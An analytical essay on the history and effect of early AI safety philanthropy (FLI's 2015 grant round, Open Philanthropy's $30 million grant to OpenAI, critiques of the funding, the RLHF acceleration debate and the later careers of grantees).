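| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the basic theory of agents and decisions) | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch thought companies would take care of robustness, preference learning and interpretability, because they can't sell products that stop working when conditions change, advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer, and developers work faster when they understand their own systems. He expected much less commercial interest in side effects, because the law is bad at punishing harm that several parties cause together. In agent foundations, he estimated that MIRI alone produced about half of the world's progress, and he saw little growth at universities.

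Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. His scores for 2020 also come after five years of grants, and he partly credits the rise of AI safety for the greater attention to robustness in reinforcement learning. But if he is roughly right, a field without the grants would have had plenty of research on robustness and preferences, and little on the theory of agents. That would be awkward for the donors, because the research that most needed philanthropy included MIRI's speciality, in which Open Philanthropy had little faith.

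For the other areas, the grants could have made a difference mainly by starting the work sooner. Critch argues that this matters even where companies would eventually have done the work themselves, because governments find it hard to require something that nobody knows how to do. If a safety technique is ten years from discovery, a company can call a rule requiring it unreasonable, but that is much harder if the technique is a year away or already exists.

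Governments also need people who know the subject when they decide to act. The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the institute had about 50 technical staff by 2025, probably more than the whole field had ten years before. A delay of 3.6 years would have seriously hampered hiring at that pace, much more than a delay of eight months.

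## The view that the early money did harm

Some critics of the seed funding say that people who warned about powerful AI helped to create the companies now racing to build it. Others say that a few donors built a narrow community that drew attention away from the harms AI already does. The two groups have little in common. Ben Landau-Taylor, who makes the first criticism, regards worries about biased algorithms as a pretext for censorship, while those who make the second think racial bias belongs at the centre of AI safety. Both criticisms cover the movement's long history, so much of what they describe happened before 2015 or after 2017.

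### From warnings to companies

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay in Palladium magazine, argues that the AI safety movement's warnings inspired people to build the thing it feared. Landau-Taylor reasons that if you persuade ambitious people that a technology will decide humanity's future, some of them will want to make it themselves. In 2013 he asked two of the movement's leaders, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether this might happen. By his account both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

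His first example is DeepMind. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to MIRI under its earlier name and met DeepMind's founder at a MIRI event. His second is OpenAI, whose founders he says drew inspiration from Yudkowsky's arguments and, more immediately, from FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2021 a group left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which soon took $500 million from FTX, a company run by one of effective altruism's largest donors. Effective altruist conferences had been inviting the leaders of AI companies to speak and recruit since 2015.

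Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and he calls these companies' work the greatest AI breakthroughs of his lifetime. He accuses the donors of failing by their own standard. A reader who welcomes faster AI could accept his whole account of events and consider the outcome a success.

Most of that history lies outside the seed grants. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and the FTX money came after 2020. Landau-Taylor describes FLI as funded by Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy's 2015 contribution paid for research proposals that FLI invited after the conference. The seed grant that fits his argument is the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. It was by far the largest, so the charge concerns the seed funding as well as the wider movement.

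### What OpenAI's founders wrote at the time

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding mission, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

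The emails support Landau-Taylor's general point. The founders started a laboratory because they believed that AI could be both immensely powerful and dangerous. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom in 2015. But none of this required a research grant, and the case that the conference in particular led to OpenAI is thin, because Landau-Taylor's evidence is the order of events and two signatures. Musk gave a different origin at the trial, testifying that OpenAI essentially came out of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for valuing humanity's survival over AI's, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But Musk had an interest in showing that he had founded OpenAI for humanity's sake, and he was recalling events of about a decade earlier.

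The jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, because it found in May 2026 that he had sued too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The emails also show that competition began at once. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. In February Musk wrote that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". A correspondent whose name is blacked out had already warned him that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. All this happened a year or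 more before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI anything.

### The $30 million grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation proposed general support of $10 million a year and the board seat. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, and he and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The foundation received no shares.

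The funder justified its grant to OpenAI by arguing that much of the important safety work would have to happen inside the companies building the most advanced systems, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted that description. It expected that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risks. That forecast looks good in 2026. But the published case for the grant doesn't discuss whether supporting such a company would bring dangerous systems sooner.

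Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant appears to have been about 22% of the OpenAI nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020. Musk donated $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), and Altman testified that Musk supplied 28% of the funding in that period, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Together these figures imply a total of about $136 million. OpenAI's own account, in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), is similar, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In September 2016 Microsoft also offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

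Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy's grants, uses this point to defend the grant. OpenAI was already more than a year old, and Moskovitz is all but certain that it would have started without the foundation. He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and so created its for-profit arm before 2019. He hopes the grant slowed AI down, and is "quite skeptical" that it sped it up.

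Moskovitz's defence is weak where it relies on the pledge of up to $1 billion from OpenAI's original funders, which OpenAI could in theory have drawn on. The court exhibits listed by Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, show that Musk's adviser withheld Musk's usual quarterly $5 million in August 2017, and that Musk told him to keep withholding it. So five months after the grant, OpenAI lost a donor who had been giving $20 million a year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year offset half of that loss. The grant probably mattered more in those months than one would expect from its 22% share.

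It is harder to say whether the money sped up progress. One of Moskovitz's critics compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of a breakthrough. Thirty draws alone would give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). If OpenAI could already afford 106 draws, thirty more would raise its chance only from 66% to 75%. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. While on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had seen investors pay for an exciting story and some smaller milestones along the way.

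The grant may even have delayed the much larger investments that came later. In September 2017 Musk's associate Shivon Zilis wrote that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This is third-hand, but it fits Moskovitz's account. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* notes that the founders were already worried that donations could never pay for human-level AI. If the grant let them put off the move to for-profit by a year, it also delayed the billions of dollars that only investors could supply.

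Open Philanthropy's endorsement may have been more valuable to OpenAI than the grant money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted the endorsement. Researchers worried about AI might have felt better about joining a company backed by the main safety donor. Moskovitz doesn't address this effect in his arguments about cash, and nobody has measured it. The foundation had hoped instead that association with a leading AI company would make safety research more respectable.

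The foundation justified the grant mainly by the partnership, so the board seat matters more than the money in judging the grant. Karnofsky gave up the seat after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. It went to Helen Toner, a former colleague of his, who took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Moskovitz says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He also says it is hard to show what difference any one director makes, and that he isn't sure what he can legally disclose. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the grant produced the main benefit the foundation expected.

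### Did RLHF speed things up?

A related complaint is about RLHF, which began partly as safety work and made chatbots easier to sell. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not one of the top ten. He put the speedup at a few tenths of a percent during those years, which might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

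A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and compared this to an extra $10 billion for AI development. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to its free and simple chat window. He argued that people had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out anyway by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

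The critic and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed that this money did three to five times as much harm as other AI investment because more of it went directly towards human-level AI. Even five times Christiano's upper figure is only 20 weeks. But the critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, which a calculation based on investment would miss.

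Another commenter replied to this defence that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. He is right, but an earlier start brings forward the harms as well as the benefits, so his case holds only if safety researchers gained more from the extra time than companies did. He argues that they did, because nobody can study how a basic method fails until someone has made it work.

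The seed funding bears a modest share of the responsibility. Christiano was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and its grant supported OpenAI's general budget while he worked there. But DeepMind was a partner in the original research, and Google paid for DeepMind's share.

### Whether a careful company helps

Defenders of the grant can argue that somebody was going to build powerful AI, and that a company without safety staff would have been worse. Altman made a similar argument in an email in May 2015, and Manheim imagines a history in which labs discover the dangers too late, which shows how the argument could be right.

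The facts of 2015 only partly fit this argument. OpenAI's founders feared Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind soon had safety researchers. Google's researchers also invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, without help from the safety movement. But OpenAI scaled up language models aggressively, while Google at first chose not to. A careful company makes the world safer if it takes the place of a careless one, but it may make the world less safe if it causes a slower rival to speed up, however many safety researchers it employs.

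### A narrow community

The second charge is about whose problems the donors paid people to study. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that AI safety has come to mean preventing catastrophes such as engineered weapons or loss of control, and that racism has come to be seen as a lesser problem that belongs to a separate field called AI ethics. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the prosperous white man as if he stood for all humanity. They say a community with that habit will see threats to Black people as a matter of bias, even though it sees threats to everyone as catastrophes.

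Silva and Oduro build on two earlier critiques. Ahmed and colleagues (2023) described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group held together by shared beliefs about catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping sources of money. They pointed out that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. Gebru and Torres (2024) traced the movement's ideas to seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced those ideologies to the eugenics movement and its beliefs about intelligence.

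The origins of an idea are poor evidence of what a grant did. Russell, Bengio and Liang were established computer scientists, and whether their research on preferences or robustness is useful doesn't depend on what some early donors believed. Gebru and Torres do agree with Landau-Taylor on one claim that the OpenAI emails support, that fear of an AI apocalypse has driven people to try to build the technology first.

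Ahmed and colleagues' description fits the seed grants better. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were advising the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation disclosed all this, and GiveWell had disclosed similar ties in 2015. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict of interest, but it doesn't bring in anyone with a different view of the dangers.

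At least at first, the research subjects were less narrow than the social circle. FLI's projects on automation and weapons, for example, did not depend on superintelligence. But Open Philanthropy's larger grants concentrated on the behaviour of advanced systems, and none of its eight main grants was primarily for research on discrimination.

Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI, gave critics some reason to think that this attention was drawn away from present harms. Asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro also examined the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out when a model is too dangerous to release. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it. Companies may deal with discrimination under other policies, so its absence from these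 documents is only weak evidence that they neglect it.

Silva and Oduro studied conference papers and found that 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The separation between the fields is real, but part of that gap comes from the study's method. They put each paper in a single category and defined ethics as the study of harms such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias could not count as safety.

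Ethics research has grown despite its separation from safety research. The two ethics conferences in their data that ran throughout the period published 138 papers in 2020 and 444 in 2025, a slightly faster rise than at the ten conferences as a whole. Safety research therefore didn't simply replace ethics research. The two can grow at the same time, and they share concerns such as human oversight and systems that nobody can explain. Ethics research might still have grown faster if it hadn't had to compete with safety research for students and money.

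Silva and Oduro's complaint about politics has less to do with the seed grants. They say safety has displaced attention to present harms in government policy, and cite recent measures in California and New York. The money that Landau-Taylor connects with political influence is also recent: $10.5 million to the RAND Corporation for AI governance in 2023, and about $15 million to AI policy groups in 2024. The grants of 2015 to 2017 went mostly to technical research. They helped determine who would later advise governments, but the larger sums came after politicians had become interested.

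### What would settle it

OpenAI's monthly accounts for 2017 to 2019 would show how close it came to running out of money, and which experiments it would have cancelled without Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year. Board minutes from the same years could show whether Karnofsky changed any decision. Early employees could say whether the foundation's support influenced their choice to join, and Sutskever could say whether the Puerto Rico conference influenced his. To test the effect of RLHF, researchers could train two versions of a language model, one with RLHF and one without, offer both through the same chat interface, and see how many people kept using each.

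Testing the second charge, that safety grants drew resources away from work on present harms, requires records from outside AI safety. If the charge is true, some foundations should have moved money from that work to safety, and some researchers should have changed subject when they did. FLI's rejected applications from 2015 would also help. If they included good proposals on discrimination or surveillance, the narrowing began with the first grants. If hardly anyone proposed such work, the narrowing had less to do with the donors' choice of winners than with who heard about the money and thought it was meant for them.

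## How funders and grantees judged the grants afterwards

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the closest thing to an audit of the 2015 round. By then the 37 projects had been running for about a year and a half. Most of the judgments came from two people with ties to FLI. Daniel Dewey had helped it run the round before he took charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, and Howie Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact there. FLI's staff read the text before publication. The update leaves most projects unnamed to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, so readers can't check most of the opinions in it. But Dewey and Lempel tried to work out which projects would have gone ahead without the money, which later judges of the seed funding rarely did.

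### Thirteen promising projects out of 37

Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He and his colleagues sorted most of the others into groups:

| Projects | Number | What the foundation thought would have happened without the round |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly good for field growth | 4 | No estimate |
| Promising enough that the foundation might have paid for them itself | 9 | Unlikely to have gone ahead |
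| Policy and strategy | 6 | At least some were somewhat likely to have gone ahead |
| Run by people or groups within effective altruism | 8 | Similar projects were somewhat likely |
| Rationality training | 2 | No estimate |

The two training grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which tries to teach people to reason better, and to its summer programme, SPARC. Open Philanthropy had since made its own grants to both.

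The groups Dewey described cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, so he left at least eight undescribed. The number may well be higher, because the groups could overlap. A policy project run by effective altruists, for example, would fit two descriptions. Dewey probably thought less of the undescribed projects than of the 13 he praised.

The foundation therefore described only nine projects, about a quarter of the total, as both promising and probably dependent on the round. It had low confidence in this assessment because it had not studied the projects in depth. Nine projects could still matter, because a young field may owe most of its growth to a few people.

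The estimate for the effective altruists may understate the grants' effect. AI Impacts already existed when it won FLI money, but without that money it would have needed another donor within a few months. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace 2015) reported that an $8,700 grant from FHI would support the project only until September 2015. FLI's $49,310 was for another year, and together the two grants were enough for one part-time researcher.

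### What Open Philanthropy's share added

FLI would have given out Musk's money whether or not Open Philanthropy contributed, so the foundation also asked what its own $1,186,000 had changed. About eight projects had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute, or roughly $150,000 per project. Some of these may also be among the eight run by effective altruists. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded the extra projects without its help. By 2017 it was less sure, because FLI might have trimmed other grants to make room for some of them.

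Six of the eight projects that nearly missed out on funding seemed to have gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected. That is a good result for such projects, but it relies on their own first-year reports. Open Philanthropy gave no such count for the other 29 projects, so it is unclear whether they did any better.

The foundation also influenced the choice of winners. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, joined FLI's review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have passed the first round without him, and took the four awards as a sign that he had been useful. The awards are weak evidence of his usefulness because he sat on the panel.

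Lempel's more mundane contribution was to help spread project budgets over three years. Musk's gift had to be spent evenly over that term, so every one-year project left money that FLI could not use later. The foundation believed that about ten projects would have lost some value without his help. Lempel concluded that the foundation's part in the round had been worth the money, but he was less confident that it had been worth his time.

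### Less than the cost of one student

Many of the projects lasted three years and had an average budget of about $60,000 a year. This surprised Open Philanthropy, which would have expected a single graduate student to cost more.

The foundation's own account from 2015 partly explains this. Finalists were told, on the advice of expert reviewers, that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants then considered withdrawing because the application was long and the sums were small. Open Philanthropy suspected that this had put off some strong teams at leading institutions, and that this was one reason deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. That gap looks more serious in 2026, when the most capable AI systems are all built with deep learning.

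FLI also had to issue its three-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan and to get their universities to approve new staff. Because a professor who takes on a doctoral student commits to several years, the round was better suited to buying some of an established researcher's time than to training new researchers, although the strongest case that the early money founded the field rests on training.

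Open Philanthropy's own university grants were much larger than FLI's. Its award to Percy Liang at Stanford, made a month after the review, was about $334,000 a year, more than five times the typical FLI budget.

### Papers, workshops and a government call

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops resulting from the round by early 2017. That is just over one paper per project, and the workshop count includes events that grantees only took part in. Some of the grants were specifically for meetings. FLI lists a project by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, to hold three workshops on how to design machines that behave ethically, and another project to hold a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. Open Philanthropy used the totals only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across the ideas, and thought its own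 money had probably added little to the totals.

The foundation also listed some less direct benefits. The one most clearly tied to the money was a grant-supported workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which the foundation thought had helped build the field. The workshop's organiser, Jacob Steinhardt, was one of the foundation's advisers. The workshop presented AI safety to the machine learning researchers the donors most wanted to reach. But workshop organisers choose their own speakers, so the event doesn't show that the wider field had accepted the subject.

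Another possible benefit was more government money. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the open letter from FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. Russell then pressed for wording similar to FLI's in an NSF call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Influencing the NSF could matter more than any single FLI grant, because the NSF has far more to spend than FLI had. But Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the grants had anything to do with the NSF's approach to Russell. The letter came out in January 2015, months before FLI chose any winners, and may on its own explain any influence FLI had on the NSF.

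The remaining claims were weaker still. Open Philanthropy thought a DARPA programme on explainable AI might be related to the publicity around the round, but had no specific evidence that the publicity had led to the programme. It also had the impression that journalists were writing about AI risk more accurately and sympathetically, but could not say how much of this was due to FLI.

### Old research under a new label

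Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried that researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway. The foundation did not say how many of the 37 projects it suspected of this.

Relabelling existing research as safety work is hard to detect from a proposal. One FLI project concerned program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a short description of what the user wants. If the user asks for a word that starts with "a", the system might return just "a", which satisfies the request but is useless. The researchers proposed to use ideas from linguistics to help the system infer what people mean. Inferring what people mean is a small version of a central problem in AI safety, but it is also an obvious topic for someone who already works on program synthesis. Nothing suggests that these researchers misdescribed their work, but a reader can't tell from their summary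 whether the grant changed their plans.

People already worried about AI, such as the effective altruists, might have found a way to work on it without the grants, while other researchers might have taken the money and relabelled what they were already doing. The grants therefore had to produce new research mainly by funding people who were interested enough to change subject but needed money to do it. The researchers behind the nine promising projects are Open Philanthropy's best guess at who these people were.

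A relabelled project can still have some value. Its researchers may go to safety workshops, get interested and change direction later. The foundation counted prompting people in neighbouring fields to think about safety as one of the round's benefits. But relabelling inflates every count of papers and grantees, including FLI's count of 43 papers.

Despite these doubts, Open Philanthropy wanted FLI to continue. In 2016 it gave FLI $100,000 for general support, praising the conference and the "unexpectedly high number of strong proposals" that followed. It was less impressed by FLI's plans for a news service and a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons. In 2017 it gave another $100,000, mainly so that FLI could run a second call for proposals. This call was limited to technical research, which excluded the kind of policy project that Open Philanthropy had been least keen to fund.

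### What FLI's founders and Musk said later

FLI had declared success long before the 2017 review. In FLI's newsletter of 31 December 2015, Conn (2015) cited a Washington Post article that called 2015 the year the movement for beneficial AI went mainstream, and claimed part of the credit for FLI. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) presents the grants and the open letters together as the year's main results. There was hardly any research to judge yet, so FLI was judging the attention it had attracted.

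In an interview recorded in May 2022 for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Max Tegmark recalled that in 2015 researchers would discuss human-level AI only "with trusted friends in a bar". He had been complaining that people didn't take AI safety seriously, and had made a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything he wasn't trying to fix. He thought FLI had been "definitely right" to take the subject seriously.

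Yet Tegmark also called the situation in 2022 "the worst-case scenario". He had hoped that capable AI would be hard to build, leaving more time for safety research, and that its makers would understand how it worked. Instead, companies had built it by scaling up systems that nobody understood. He later argued for a halt to AI development. In *The case for halting AI development*, a reader's comment on a summary by Madhav quotes Tegmark as calling the competition to develop AI a "suicide race".

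None of this is an assessment of the grants. Tegmark could consistently think that the grants were a good bet and that the world was losing, because if AI advances faster than expected, an early start on safety research is worth more, even though less of the research will be finished in time.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped found both FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a partner in the round's largest project. He had also invested in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, to displace investors who cared less about safety. "Plan A failed," he said of this strategy in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. His judgment is relevant to Open Philanthropy's $30 million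 grant to OpenAI, because the foundation had also hoped to influence a leading company from the inside, but it has little bearing on the grants to universities.

In April 2026 Tallinn told the physicist and podcaster Stephen Hsu that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI and less than $1 billion on making it safe, though he added that the second figure depends on what one counts. He also said that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to work on safety. According to Tallinn, that plan stopped working once OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and xAI. He was judging the race between companies, which can get worse even while the research field grows quickly.

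Musk sounds the most regretful, but about his gifts to OpenAI rather than the money he gave FLI. "I was a fool who provided them free funding," he testified in his suit against OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. As the plaintiff, he had good reason to present those gifts as charity that OpenAI had exploited. Paul Christiano, who led one of the FLI projects, has weighed the good and harm of his RLHF work at OpenAI, rather than of his FLI project.

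### What 17 researchers thought had gone wrong

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports 17 interviews that he carried out for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked people working on AI safety whether their community had made any big mistakes. These were the main answers:

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
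| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the public | 6 |
| Helping to bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | 5 |
| Deferring to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Being too close to the AI companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting government and public opinion | 3 |

The numbers are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. Everyone McLean interviewed at least partly accepted that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so the sample includes no one who entirely rejected the field's premise. People who left the field disappointed are probably underrepresented too, since he looked for senior people he could easily reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. But McLean asked only about mistakes, so the interviewees' complaints don't mean they thought the community had failed.

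The interviewees were judging a whole community over many years, and only some of their complaints concern the seed grants. Two wanted more contact with universities. They pointed out that much safety research appears only on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where it gets out quickly but usually gets less peer review. Bringing the subject into universities was a main purpose of the early grants, so the complaint suggests that this work was still unfinished eight years later. It doesn't show that the grants failed, because an academic branch of the field may have grown alongside the one on the forums.

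The more serious complaint was that the safety community had helped found the leading AI companies. Daniel Filan compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Adam Gleave said the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, since ChatGPT had got politicians' attention. Of the three AI companies, only OpenAI had received one of the main seed grants.

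### Why the verdicts differ

In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought its money had probably added little to the wider benefits of the FLI round, whereas Alexander Berger now says the foundation "jumpstarted" the field. Both could be true, because the earlier judgment concerned $1.2 million added to a round that Musk was already paying for, and Berger is talking about a decade of grants. The 2017 judgment is more persuasive, since a funder has no obvious reason to understate its own effect and Berger has money to raise. The praise for particular projects in the 2017 assessment deserves more caution, because Dewey had helped to run the round and FLI's staff had seen the text.

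Hindsight explains some of the other differences. One FLI project studied an agent that changes its own program only when it can prove that the change is safe. To trust its new version, the agent has to trust that version's proofs. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The researchers proposed to build a simple working model of some partial solutions. In 2015 this was a reasonable question about future machines. The leading systems of 2023, however, learned from huge amounts of data and did not rely on proofs about their own programs. Four of McLean's interviewees thought the field had done too much of some kinds of theoretical research.

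Evan Hubinger defended the theorists, saying that when they did much of this work there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best available option. He is right that experiments became far more informative later. But Open Philanthropy noticed in 2015 that the FLI round lacked deep learning, and by 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind were running the experiments that led to RLHF. The round could therefore have included more practical work without anyone foreseeing ChatGPT.

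Opinions of policy work, by contrast, have become more favourable. In 2017 Open Philanthropy doubted it would have wanted to fund any of the six policy and strategy projects itself. By 2023 some of McLean's interviewees regretted that the field had ignored governments for so long, and Open Philanthropy was giving millions of dollars to AI governance. It had reviewed the six projects only briefly and did not name them, so it is unclear whether they were poor or policy just seemed less urgent in 2017.

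## Where the grantees and their students went

In a 2017 review, Open Philanthropy guessed that nine of FLI's 37 projects were both promising and unlikely to have happened without the money. The recipients' careers since then offer a way to check such guesses. If the grants brought new people into AI safety, some recipients should have switched to it after 2015 and stayed. If the grants mostly funded people who were already committed, the recipients who work on AI safety today should also have been working on it in 2014, and the rest should have returned to their earlier work.

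### What a grant could change

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *$11M AI safety research program launched* names all 37 lead recipients. FLI recommended about $1.95 million for five of them to fund a research centre, workshops or training. That left about $5 million of the planned $7 million for 32 research projects, an average of roughly $160,000 for up to three years. The smallest grant was $20,000, for Kaj Sotala's project on whether machines can learn moral concepts the way people do.

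A grant this size changes little for a professor with an established laboratory. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when he won his FLI grant, Manuela Veloso was a past president, and Francesca Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. But for a doctoral student or someone between jobs, $50,000 can determine what they work on for the next year.

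The project descriptions are a poor guide to who stayed in the field. Only 11 of the 37 summaries mention AI that matches or exceeds people in general ability. Paul Christiano's and Owain Evans's summaries do not mention it, though both have spent most of the years since working on the dangers of such systems.

### Twelve careers

The table sorts twelve of the better-known recipients by their main work since the grant. Those in the top row have worked mostly on the risk that AI systems might pursue the wrong goals or escape human control. Those in the middle row have done some safety work, but more research or management in other areas.

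| Main work since the grant | Number | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | 6 | Christiano, Evans, Katja Grace, Ramana Kumar, Stuart Russell, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Mainstream AI with some safety work | 4 | Vincent Conitzer, Percy Liang, Long Ouyang, Rossi |
| Other AI research | 2 | Stefano Ermon, Veloso |

Half of the twelve are in the top row, but the share among all 37 is almost certainly lower. People become well known in AI safety partly by staying in it, so a list of familiar names leaves out most of those who left. FLI's own record of the round doesn't correct this bias because it lists no papers or events after 2016.

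At least three of the six in the top row were already committed to AI safety when FLI funded them. Christiano wrote a paper on logic with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013. Russell warned about superintelligent machines in a 2014 newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, and Grace was running AI Impacts.

### What the grants did for the committed

Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2015. In his FLI project, he looked for a middle way between having a person approve every decision an AI system makes and letting the system pursue its goal unsupervised. The system would make the decision its operator would have made if asked. He noted in his summary that the system may predict the operator wrongly, and that some decisions are too complicated for the operator to judge without help.

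RLHF, which he worked on two years later, has a similar structure. A second model learns to predict people's judgments, and its predictions are used in place of those judgments during training. The grant may have given him time to develop the idea, though he was already looking for ways to keep people in control of capable machines.

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his next job as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he was to design and run tests of the most capable models. He now gives his main post as executive director of ARC, which develops ways to analyse the inside of neural networks. He also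 advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Two months later he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nothing slowed AI down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

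Christiano's place on the committee is weak evidence that the grants made the difference, though it is among the best examples their defenders could cite. He had chosen his subject before FLI existed. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the committee, reached that more senior position through ordinary academic machine learning. His research on proving that networks resist attack advanced without any of the main early grants.

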